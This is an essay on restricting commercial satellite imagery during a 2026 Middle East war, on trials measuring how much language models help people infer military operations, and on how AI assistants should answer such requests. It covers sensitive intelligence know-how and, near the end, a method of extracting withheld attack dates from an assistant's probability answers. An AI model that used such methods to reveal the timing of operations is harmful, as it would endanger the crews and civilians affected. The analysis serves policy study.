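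However, other suppliers can fill much of the gap when American companies stop offering images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). One Chinese company took advantage of the halt by making its regular Middle East images free to subscribers, according to China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force*. A Dubai company advertised that its customers faced no export-licence delays. Duveiller expects governments will eventually be able to control only the most detailed images, which come from a few countries' military satellites.

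Journalists, aid groups and researchers often can't switch suppliers as easily, and their work suffered. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. News organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as probably an American Tomahawk. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) says that a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to numerous news reports. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said in the article that even a two-week delay makes it harder to establish facts while events are still developing.

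The restrictions also reached well beyond American bases, further than was needed to protect aircraft at Prince Sultan. According to a New York Times report from November, summarised by Abdel-Ghani (2026) in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, they covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces are not officially stationed. This made it harder for investigators to identify destroyed buildings and the weapons used against them. The report also warned of consequences for aid groups that assess the needs of displaced people and for experts who monitor Iran's nuclear programme.

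The US government also had a conflict of interest in asking for secrecy. Early in the war, commercial images had embarrassed it by showing more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. The government is the image companies' largest customer, which makes a voluntary request hard to refuse. In 2022, American officials had encouraged the same industry to publish images of Russian forces in Ukraine. When independent images disappear, the public depends more on what each side chooses to release. Bill Greer, who co-founded a non-profit satellite service, warned in The Wall Street Journal that such a selection can mislead people even if every picture is real.

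This evidence supports briefly delaying images of active bases much better than it supports withholding images of a whole region indefinitely. Planet had begun restoring images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but access was still only partial in November. By then the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. The European Union was also restricting its own satellite images of the Middle East to protect European interests against possible threats, according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) describes an investigation that found a 24-hour delay for Gaza and the West Bank.

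Some American commanders have emphasized adapting more. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said war games should include an enemy who uses commercial images to choose targets. Hegseth said that when adversaries supply intelligence to Iran, "ultimately we move things around". Moving aircraft makes old pictures misleading, no matter who sold them, but forces cannot move a runway or a fuel depot.

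The government would find it even harder to use restrictions to hide a coming operation. Planet's two-week delay began nine days into the war, long after the build-up had become public. To conceal a build-up, the government would have to ask companies to stop selling images before the attack. If they suddenly stopped for one region, customers would notice and could infer that an operation was coming. A permanent delay on images of all military bases would avoid that signal, but it would also limit what the public could see in peacetime.

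## How much does a model add to what a person could already do?

Nobody appears to have measured how much a language model helps a person infer a military operation from public signals. Trials in biology and computer security show that the gain depends heavily on the task. Accounts of intelligence work suggest that models save a lot of time collecting and sorting material, but there is much less evidence that they improve judgement about whether and when an attack will come.

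### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers measure uplift, the gain over other available tools, by comparing groups of people on the same task. One group gets a model and ordinary search, and the control group gets ordinary search alone. The groups are separate because if one person tried the same problem with and without a model, the first attempt would help with the second. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, which tends to even out differences in ability. The people who score the results don't know which group produced them.

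Some organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The second usage doesn't measure what people can do with the model, because a new version can outperform the old one without helping anyone do more than they could with a search engine.

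A biology trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, shows how the method works. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked the control group from chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together before anyone assessed it.

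Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the group without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

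The trial could have missed a large benefit because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the trial ended up with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial of military warning that counted only whether people named the right day would have the same problem.

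Models helped much more with written and programming problems in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems of both kinds. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

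Results in computer security fall in between. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people on simulated attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first steps.

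Forecasting a military operation is desk work, like Zhang and colleagues' problems and unlike growing cells. It differs from those problems because they had settled answers and a model could have learned much of the necessary science in training, whereas no textbook contains the date of a future attack.

Each result also applies only to the models tested. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 but only 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. Such trials are also slow and expensive. According to an essay from the evaluation group METR (2026), the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

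The measured benefit also depends on what the control group uses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared novices using the company's new model, Beam, with novices using another company's model, Kimi K3. Beam helped less, but the sample was too small to show a reliable difference. This comparison tests what a new model adds when others are already available, which a company needs to know before a release, but it does not test what models add to search. A control group with plain search is also becoming less realistic as search engines put AI summaries above their results.

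### A trial on past crises

There seems to be no published uplift trial on open-source intelligence or military warning. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found none that measured whether AI assistance led to better decisions. It also reports that GPT-4o scored 91 percent on multiple-choice questions about computer security, while human experts averaged 72 percent. But when other researchers tested models on analysts' actual work, none wrote acceptable reports on complex attackers. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but the contrast shows why a high test score can't replace a trial with people.

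The closest experiment concerns forecasting in general. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) had 991 people answer forecasting questions and found that assistants based on language models improved their accuracy. The control group also had a model, but a less advanced one that gave no numerical predictions, so the experiment measured the value of a better assistant rather than how much people gain over search alone.

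*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated. The experiment tested a training course, but a similar one could test how much a model helps analysts warn of imminent military operations.

Researchers could measure how much a model adds by testing people on past crises, which would avoid exposing current forces. For each crisis, they would build a closed archive of what was public on a particular morning. Participants would search it for the same number of hours, half with a model and half with a plain search engine. Some of the crises would be build-ups that ended peacefully. Participants would estimate the probability of an attack on each day and the probability of no attack at all, and a computer could score these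 forecasts. Graders who didn't know which group a participant was in could check whether the participant's written reasons followed from the evidence.

The researchers could also test what kind of help the model gives by handing half of each group a ready-made dossier of the most relevant documents. If the model helped only people without the dossier, it would be helping them find material. If it helped people with the dossier just as much, it would be improving their judgement. Comparing the forecasts of people who used the model with the model's own forecasts would show whether the people were adding anything.

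The number of participants the trial needs depends on how much the model helps. Suppose it improves forecasts by 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small compared with the differences between people. The researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need about 300 in each group at the stricter 0.5 percent level that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims. The trial also needs enough crises, because even a thousand participants working on three crises would show only how much the model helped with those three.

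The hardest part of the experiment would be keeping the outcome of each crisis from the model. If the model finished training after a crisis, its training data may include the outcome, and limiting it to a closed archive wouldn't remove that. Since some participants would also remember famous crises, the researchers could choose ones that few people wrote about. They could then ask the model about each outcome without the archive and drop any crisis it can recall. They should publish the size of the effect but not the combinations of evidence that worked, since armed forces may still have the same habits.

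### From scattered text to a hidden fact

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from similar problems. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that models can connect accounts under false names to real people, or to each other, better than earlier methods could. The researchers used only publicly available models and split the work into summarising, searching and ranking. Because each step looks harmless, they doubted that AI companies could block it. Deanonymization is very close to the mosaic problem, since hundreds of posts can together identify their writer even though any one of them may reveal almost nothing.

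Identifying a date takes less information than identifying a person, but that information may be harder to get. Picking one day out of thirty takes about five bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates, while picking one person out of a million takes about 20. An anonymous writer's job, home town and interests last for years and appear repeatedly in their posts. The information needed to identify an operation's date may never become public, and it doesn't exist yet if the leader hasn't decided.

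In *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024), the former oversight official Adam Klein argues that an adversary's model would have two advantages, skill and scale, in guessing the words blacked out of government documents. It could find patterns in how officials write and redact, including some that people would miss. If the government releases a document twice and blacks out less the second time, the model can learn from the words the second version reveals. The model's scale would save time for the few analysts who know the subject. Most of its guesses might be wrong, but analysts could throw those out, and a few good ones would justify the effort. Klein presents this as a risk to prepare for and doesn't report a test.

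The argument about scale applies only partly to the timing of operations. A model can read more than an analyst, but someone still has to check the leads it produces. Suppose it produces 200 leads, one of which is right, and an analyst can check ten a day in no particular order. The analyst will find the right one within 20 days. That is quick enough when the search is for a document from 1998, but if the attack is tomorrow, the chance of finding the right lead in time is 5 percent.

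Bad guesses about an attack are also harder to rule out than bad guesses about a redacted word, which an analyst can compare with stolen files or later releases. Little happens while a redacted word remains unknown. Often the only conclusive check on a predicted attack date is to wait for it, and a government that acts on a wrong date may exhaust its air defence crews or strike first for no reason.

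The argument about skill depends on having enough examples. American officials have redacted a huge number of documents, and Klein notes that the State Department's own AI tool had reviewed more than 450,000 cables. But large American strikes are rare, and their planners sometimes stage decoys. Klein's reasoning should therefore work best when the same force does much the same thing many times. The B-52 raids during the Vietnam War followed repeated procedures, which gave the enemy warning. Insurgent attacks in Afghanistan were also repetitive, and the US military and its allies built a system to predict them.

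### Raven Sentry

As American troops left Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020, the coalition lost many of the informants and surveillance aircraft that had warned it of attacks. Its intelligence staff responded with Raven Sentry, an AI system that used only unclassified sources to predict attacks on provincial and district centres. The main public account is Spahr's *Raven Sentry* (2024). Spahr was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate that developed the system, so he knows it well but is not neutral.

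Analysts first described what earlier attacks had in common, including some patterns that went back to the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Afghan partners pointed out signs that Americans had overlooked. The team then found past attacks in press reports and reviewed commercial satellite images and social media posts from the weeks before each one. Engineers from Silicon Valley trained the system on this history. It raised its risk estimate for a region when it detected unusual activity, and adjusted the estimate for conditions such as the weather. It usually issued a warning only when several anomalies coincided.

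Because the team used only unclassified material, it could work with engineers who had no security clearance and share the results with Afghan forces. But analysts had to enter much of the early data by hand and keep adapting the system as report formats changed. Social media was less useful than satellite images because its quality was uneven and its locations were vague.

In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry was about 70 percent accurate. Spahr doesn't define the figure, which could be the share of attacks the system predicted or the share of its warnings that were followed by an attack. In tests involving more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, the system gave over 48 hours' warning in most cases, which was the team's goal. Spahr gives no false alarm rate, but says the team deliberately accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening.

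The 70 percent is harder to interpret because the warnings cover long periods and Spahr doesn't say how often the centres came under attack. In his example, the system predicted that the Jalalabad provincial centre would be attacked between 1 and 12 July. If attacks on a centre came at random about once every ten days, a 12-day warning based on no information would be right 70 percent of the time. It would be right only 18 percent of the time if they came once every two months, and 70 percent would then be impressive.

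Even so, the project is good evidence that public sources can contain usable signs of a coming attack. But the team treated each warning as a reason to look more closely at an area and checked it against classified images and intercepted communications, which a private person couldn't do. The result also doesn't carry over easily to a single large air strike, because Raven Sentry had 18 years of attacks to learn from, and the attackers had to move among people who noticed them and sometimes closed their markets early.

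### The Marines' trial

Raven Sentry was a specialised system built before today's chat assistants. In 2024, American Marines tried generative AI on a broader range of intelligence work. *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025) reports that they used it to interpret intelligence as well as collect it. According to OODA Loop's brief of the same title, the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit tested the tool while training around the Pacific. Officers said they used it to translate, summarise and search thousands of foreign open-source items much faster than they could by hand.

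The unit also used the tool to check its own visibility. The tool's maker, Vannevar Labs (2025), quotes Captain Kristin Enzenauer, who said it picked out and summarised every mention of the unit in foreign media. The staff presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly". A force that reads its own coverage this way can learn what it has revealed, so faster reading can also help the side trying to keep a secret.

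The trial had no control group, and the public accounts don't report how many summaries were wrong or whether any commander made a better decision because of them. Officers can easily tell that a job takes less time, but it is harder for them to notice what a summary left out, because they would have to read the originals. So there is fairly good evidence that the model speeds up reading, but almost none that it improves warning.

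### Cheap collection and sound judgement

By 2026 a private person could build a monitoring tool that would once have required a team. Elie Habib, who runs the music streaming company Anghami, used AI to write the code for a website called World Monitor in one weekend. In *'God's view'* (Forster), a report for AFP, he estimated that writing it by hand would have taken at least a year. The site shows more than 450 data sources on a single screen, including webcams, news headlines and a map of protests and GPS jamming. By the time of the report, soon after the war with Iran began, it had received 4.4 million visits. A similar site, Monitor the Situation, had more than 3,200 simultaneous viewers at one point.

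If Habib's estimate is even roughly right, AI helped him enormously to build a tool that collects information. He didn't claim that it helped him as much to understand that information. He told AFP that he wanted to extract "the signals from the noise" and that for him there was still "too much noise". If each of 450 sources shows something unusual one day in thirty for ordinary reasons, the screen will show about 15 unusual things every day, even in peacetime. Adding sources makes a real warning more likely to appear, but it also gives the viewer more false alarms to rule out.

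Some of what the viewer sees will be false. Palmieri and colleagues cite research on 48 online communities of professional open-source and threat analysts, which found that about 9 percent of the content they circulated was misinformation. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, warned in the AFP report of a real risk that a model will invent answers when it has to decide what is significant or what caused what. Some dashboards also show live bets, so the same rumour can appear as both a headline and a betting price. A pin on a map gives analysts little of the information they need to judge how intelligence was produced or how accurate it is. Pfaff (2026) writes in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in a CIA journal, that they must constantly evaluate both.

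Financial analysts offer the best evidence of what happens when information becomes easier to collect but not to judge. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied nearly 47,000 company forecasts from before and after the data provider FactSet added AI to its platform in December 2023. Afterwards, reports that cited FactSet used 26 percent more sources and covered 24 percent more topics, and analysts published them sooner. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, such as those in small teams or revising several companies' forecasts on the same day.

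A statistical program given the same information did not become less accurate, so Xue and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to limited human attention rather than the quality of the material. They could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used the AI, so some of the difference may have other causes. If their explanation is right, the problem could be serious for warning analysts, who have the most to read and the least time during a crisis. A model that ranks and reconciles reports might help them, but one that only finds more reports could make their forecasts worse.

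### Who gains most?

Uplift can look different as a ratio and as an amount. In an invented example, a beginner recognises 2 of 100 coming attacks without a model and 8 with one, while a large intelligence service goes from 50 to 60. The beginner improves fourfold and the service by a fifth, but the service gains more warnings, ten compared with six. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues similarly about biological weapons that states may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, yet a modest improvement can matter more when they combine it with specialists and private data. No study has compared users in this way for military warning, so the differences described here are inferences from what each user already has and can do.

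A state with its own satellites gains little from public reports about ships it can already photograph. A model could still help it translate, search its files and watch regions that its analysts neglect. Even an unreliable model may be worth having, because the state can check weak leads by satellite, much as the Raven Sentry team checked them against other classified sources. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, reports that Chinese military media and researchers have argued for using generative AI in intelligence work. It also warns that models trained to follow Communist Party ideology could make the analysis less objective.

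A smaller state may gain the most practical benefit from a model. It has officers who can judge a warning, and air defences and leaders that it can move in response, but it lacks the satellites and large staffs of a major power. Models can replace some of the staff but not the satellites, though the state can buy images or find labelled ones like those MizarVision published in 2026. Its biggest weakness is that it may be unable to check whether a stronger opponent has planted false signals.

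An armed group can do even less without a model, and even a rough warning could help its leaders hide. Its members can pool their skills, which is likely to help organised groups turn information into action, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. But the group has few ways to tell a good alarm from a bad one, and moving its leaders at every alarm will wear it out. If its sources are mostly news and social media, it will also be easy to deceive.

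To profit, a gambler only needs a more accurate estimate than the market price. If a contract costs 10 cents and a model correctly puts the chance at 15 percent, the gambler can expect to make 5 cents a share. Once enough traders use equally good models, the price will move to 15 cents and the profit will disappear, even though they are all better informed than before. Someone who already knows the plan, as prosecutors say the soldier who bet on the Maduro raid did, doesn't need a model to predict it.

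Civilians usually need to know whether to leave a city in the next few weeks, and strategic warning is enough to answer that without predicting the hour of an attack. A model can translate an official notice, explain what it means and compare the situation with earlier crises, which an ordinary person might struggle to do alone. This may be a large gain for someone who starts with a few headlines in one language. The main danger is a confident false alarm, because a family has no intelligence staff to check it before they leave their home and jobs.

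## How should an assistant answer such requests?

An assistant can usefully discuss whether a military operation is likely, explain the public evidence and help people protect themselves. It has much less reason to track a particular unit for a stranger or to say when and where an attack will happen. The published rules of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI leave most of this to judgement, since none appears to deal directly with inferring an operation from public facts.

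### What the developers' rules cover

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Anthropic forbids people to use its models to interfere with the operation of military bases, develop targeting software or promote violence. It also forbids using the models to track a person or a person's property without consent, and gives "battlefield management" as an example. Someone who asks whether a war is likely breaks none of these rules. A request for a destroyer's current position is harder to classify. The ship is not a person, and a state's warship may not count as a person's property, but a commander could use the answer to manage a battle.

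Anthropic restricts combining individually harmless facts about people, but has no matching rule for facts about military forces, such as a fleet. Users may not, for example, build profiles of individuals for sale without their consent or compile dossiers to harass someone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the mosaic problem as it applies to citizens in a statement about mass surveillance quoted by Techyes, warning that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life.

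OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ruled out helping with severe harms such as war crimes, terrorism and mass surveillance. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and being honest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them broadly similar, with those prohibitions unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. But naming an attack date would foreseeably help some people and get others killed. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases like this one.

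In October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred customers from compromising other people's privacy, including by aggregating information about them or monitoring them, from real-money gambling, and from use for "national security or intelligence purposes" without the company's approval. An intelligence officer who used ChatGPT to summarise foreign newspapers would presumably have needed that approval, but it is unclear whether a hobbyist with a map of ship sightings would have needed it too.

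The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI banned tracking people without their consent and helping terrorists, but allowed exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm. xAI's policy in 2025 was shorter and more permissive. It mainly required users to obey the law and not to harm people or develop weapons of mass destruction.

Most of these rules protect individuals or forbid help with violence, so they do not settle how to answer an apparently peaceful user who asks about a military unit. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. That leaves three main positions on how to answer these requests.

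### Answer, refuse or leave out the date

People who think an assistant should answer freely argue that all the evidence is lawfully public. They add that reporters and scholars routinely combine public facts, and that an American appeals court declined to call this espionage even when Edmund Heine did it for Nazi Germany. They also argue that a capable enemy already watches its opponent's forces, so refusing mostly keeps the answer from ordinary people. They conclude that an assistant should treat a question about a coming strike like any other question about the news. OpenAI took a similar position on discussion in general in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, writing that no idea is off limits unless the model causes significant harm.

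The argument that an answer adds nothing because the facts are already public is weakest when the user lacks the people to find, translate and compare those facts. An armed group may have access to every relevant fact and still be in this position, and a model can do the work for it. Supporters of the argument can reply that nobody has measured such a gain for military warning, and that the missing piece is often a decision no public source contains. That reply is good when the question is whether a war will come, but poor when a user wants to follow a unit from day to day, because labour is then most of what the user lacks.

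The case for refusing is that facts which are harmless separately can together reveal the time of an attack (the mosaic problem), and this could get the attacking crews killed. The assistant would be combining the facts itself, without being able to check who is asking, and nobody can take the answer back once a user has read it. By this argument, it should refuse even if each fact has been on a front page.

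These premises would also rule out most analysis of foreign affairs. Anyone who reads a minister's threat beside a map of air bases has combined two facts, and some unknown reader might always know a third. David Pozen made the same complaint about the mosaic argument as used in court. Supporters of refusal can answer by limiting refusal to combinations that point to the time and place of a coming attack. This position is far more reasonable, but they then have to give up the claim that combining facts is itself the harm.

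A refusal can also give information away. Suppose an assistant refuses 90 percent of the time when a strike will come within 48 hours, because the evidence then looks alarming, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. A refusal is nine times as likely before a strike, so a user who had put the chance of a strike at 2.7 percent could raise that estimate to 20 percent after being refused. To avoid this, the assistant has to decide whether to refuse based on the kind of question, regardless of what the evidence shows that day.

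Others would have the assistant discuss how likely an operation is but withhold its precise timing and location. They reason that most people need only strategic warning, while tactical warning causes most of the military harm. If an assistant can give strategic warning without tactical warning, it can serve the public with little harm to the crews.

A determined user can get around this separation. If the assistant puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent by Thursday and 45 percent by Friday, subtraction gives 25 percent for Friday alone. To prevent this, the assistant would have to stick to a few long periods, such as the next month, and decline to adjust them on request, which makes its answers less precise for everyone. Withholding dates is also in some tension with honesty, although an assistant that openly declines to give them deceives no one unless it also claims to have no view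 about the day when it has a strong one.

The conflict between being honest and withholding militarily useful information is mild at present because models seldom have evidence that an operation is more likely on one day than the next. An assistant can honestly say so without withholding anything of military value. If models became good at predicting timing, that answer would be false, and a developer would have to choose between the two aims.

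The evidence best supports the third position as a default. That position keeps nearly everything of value in the first and restricts answers where the argument for refusal is strongest.

### What makes an answer more dangerous

An assistant gives much the same answer to everyone who sends the same message, so choosing an answer is more like setting a policy than deciding whether to trust one person. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message. The best reply depends on how many of them would misuse it, how much harm they would do, and how much the others would lose from a refusal.

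Some requests are more likely than others to come from hostile users. Suppose 100,000 people ask whether a war is likely this month, and ten of them want to help the target's forces. Another 100 people, including the same ten, ask for the hourly position of one squadron. Those ten are 0.01 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The numbers are invented, but when few ordinary people have any use for a request, a larger share of those making it will tend to be hostile.

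A user's stated purpose is weaker evidence. A spy can easily claim to be a traveller, so a harmless explanation shouldn't lead the assistant to share much more. An admission that the user wants to warn a target deserves far more weight, because few people would say that falsely. The assistant can also consider whether the request fits the stated purpose. A traveller needs to know whether the airport will be open, but doesn't need to know where a refuelling tanker is.

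The risk of an answer depends on both how precise and how recent the information is. A ship's exact position from the last hour is useful to someone who wants to attack it, but its exact position last year, or a report that ships are somewhere in the Gulf, is much less so. Tracking a named unit is riskier than answering once, because repeated observations show its routine and let the user notice changes. The possible harm also depends on the operation. A wrong or indiscreet answer about a long-announced exercise matters little, but one about a raid with a few helicopters could get everyone on board killed.

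Developers often consider what a user could find without the assistant. If the answer is already in the news, refusing protects nobody. But the user also loses little from a refusal when the information is easy to find, so availability is a better argument against strict rules than for requiring the assistant to answer. Requests are difficult when the facts are public but the user would need days to collect them.

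A warning may reach both a family and an air defence commander in the same city. The family can do a lot with a warning that covers the next month, such as fill prescriptions or move in with relatives elsewhere. The commander gains most from learning the hour. A less exact answer therefore loses more of its value to the commander than to the family, which makes precision the best single guide to answering such requests.

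### Five requests

The three positions disagree less about actual requests than about principles.

| Request | Answer freely | Refuse combinations | Withhold timing and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller deciding whether to fly | Full assessment | Official advice only | Risk during the trip |
| Reporter assessing a build-up | Full analysis | Help with separate sources | Analysis without a date or live positions |
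| Gambler wanting a date | Best guess at the day | Refusal | Broad likelihood only |
| User wanting alerts on one unit | Alerts | Refusal | Refusal |
| Soldier offering inside knowledge | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

In mid-February 2026, a traveller might have held a ticket to Tel Aviv for the first week of March. An assistant could have explained the official travel advice and the airline's rebooking terms, then estimated the chance of an attack before or during the trip. If changing the ticket cost $300 and being stranded would have cost $5,000, the change was worth making at any probability above 6 percent. An assistant that put the risk at 30 percent could have recommended the change without predicting the day of the attack. Someone due at the airport tonight needs a more immediate answer, but the assistant can still base it on closures, cancellations and official warnings. Even people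 who object to an assistant combining facts should accept an answer that points to these sources.

The reporter wants to know whether the American build-up in the Caribbean in December 2025 went beyond a show of force. An assistant could compare it with earlier build-ups, including ones that ended peacefully, and set out what else might explain each movement. It could also check whether ten articles all relied on one official. A rule against combining facts would forbid most of this work, and the public relies on such work to learn whether its government's statements are true. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the journalist uses the models for a purpose those rules forbid. An assistant can't verify that someone is a journalist, but it doesn't need to, because this analysis would be acceptable for anyone. The positions differ on whether an assistant should give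 a unit's present location. An assistant that withholds it can still help the reporter examine where the unit was last month.

The gambler asks which day to bet on. OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling may or may not have covered a forecast that a user then bets on. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personalised recommendations about specific investments before someone relies on them, but does not mention prediction-market contracts. The stronger reason to withhold a date is that it would be just as useful to a spy. An assistant can still explain what would make the contract pay, that the price already reflects the news, and that the seller may know more than the buyer. If nothing in the evidence favours one day, the assistant should say so. Those who favour answering freely would add a best guess, and could fairly say that the gambler has accepted the risk of losing, but the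 crews have not accepted the risk to themselves.

A user who asks for an alert whenever a named squadron moves wants current, precise and repeated information. Once the alerts are running, the assistant may have no chance to consider who is reading them. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents, which are models that carry out tasks over time, to track individuals' movements without notice or consent. That would cover a named pilot, but a squadron is not an individual, so the assistant again has to use judgement. If the user is a pilot's mother, for example, it can help her find the information that the armed forces publish for families, and news of the squadron once it has come home. If hobbyists already post such movements, as defenders of open access will argue, she can read those posts without the assistant adding its own, more constant monitoring.

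The soldier says that his unit leaves on Thursday and asks what this means for the price of a contract. All three positions lead to refusal, because even the case for answering freely depends on the facts being public, and this one isn't. Anthropic forbids misusing confidential information, and such a trade can lead to prosecution, as it did for Gannon Van Dyke. The assistant should not use the date, even to work out something that looks harmless, such as the likely weather at the destination. It should ask him not to add details, since typing a secret into a commercial service may already be a breach, and suggest that he talk to his security officer. If he believes the operation is illegal, the assistant can explain how to reach a lawyer, an inspector general or a legislator authorised to hear him, which doesn't require knowing when the unit leaves.

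### What reporters and analysts hold back

Journalists have long faced a version of this choice. After the Maduro raid, Semafor reported that the New York Times and The Washington Post had learned of it shortly before it began and held off publishing to avoid endangering American troops. Joe Kahn, the Times's executive editor, disputed part of this, saying the paper had neither verified details of the operation nor a story ready to print, and had not withheld a story at the administration's request.

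An older case shows that restraint can do harm. In April 1961 the New York Times learned that CIA-trained exiles were about to invade Cuba. It published a story ten days before the landing at the Bay of Pigs, but its editors removed the CIA's role and the statement that the invasion was imminent. The landing failed. President Kennedy, who had complained about the press coverage, later told the paper's managing editor that printing more might have saved the country from a colossal mistake. The paper could have protected the exiles by withholding only the timing. Omitting the CIA's role also shielded the plan from public criticism, and Americans could have debated the wisdom of an invasion without knowing its date.

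The Pentagon set similar limits for reporters who travelled with its units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They could give approximate troop strengths, but agreed not to report future operations or the specific locations of units without permission. When Geraldo Rivera of Fox News drew a map in the sand on live television showing where the troops around him were and where they were going, the military objected and he left Iraq. Such rules are not a neutral standard, because they serve the military's interests as well as the soldiers' safety, but they show one way in practice to separate general information from current, precise details.

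Unlike an assistant, an editor can phone an official, hear the objection and judge whether it is genuine. Editors decide on one story at a time, usually after checking it, and can publish any withheld details a day later. An assistant writes thousands of private answers, many from unverified material, and no colleague reads them first, so it needs simpler limits than an editor does. The comparison with the Maduro raid is also limited, because the newspapers had reportedly learned of a real plan, while an assistant usually has only an estimate.

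Open-source analysts often delay publication. During the war in Ukraine, DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front line, held back updates on some Ukrainian advances. Other analysts declined to post current Ukrainian positions while posting Russian ones as soon as they could confirm them.

### One rule for every state's forces?

Those analysts had chosen a side, as volunteers are free to do. An assistant answers people in many countries, including some that are at war with each other, so its developer has to decide whether to apply the same rule to every army.

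An assistant that treated invaders and defenders differently would be deciding which wars are just, often from disputed facts, and then giving one side a military advantage. There is a serious argument for doing this, since a government that invades its neighbour has no right to surprise, and a warning can let civilians escape. On this view, an assistant should reveal as much as it can about an invader's plans and protect the defender's. But it would have to identify the invader before the invasion. In early 2022 Russia was describing its build-up as exercises. The American government called the Caracas raid a law-enforcement operation, while other governments called it a breach of international law.

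OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society. The passage is about instructions, but the same caution applies to a model that would judge a conflict before deciding whom to warn.

The companies that make assistants aren't neutral. OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships* presents these partnerships as a way to help democracies defend their populations and institutions. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with selected government customers. A company can reasonably choose which governments to work for, but that choice doesn't justify telling a family in Caracas less about the danger to their city than it would tell a family in Kyiv about theirs.

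An assistant could follow the same rule for all users, sharing the likelihood of an attack and advice on staying safe but refusing to track military units in real time. In February 2022, it could have told a family in Kharkiv that an invasion was a real possibility, that the American and British governments expected one, and what to pack. Strategic warning of this kind could have saved lives, and an outright ban on discussing coming operations would have stopped the assistant from giving it.

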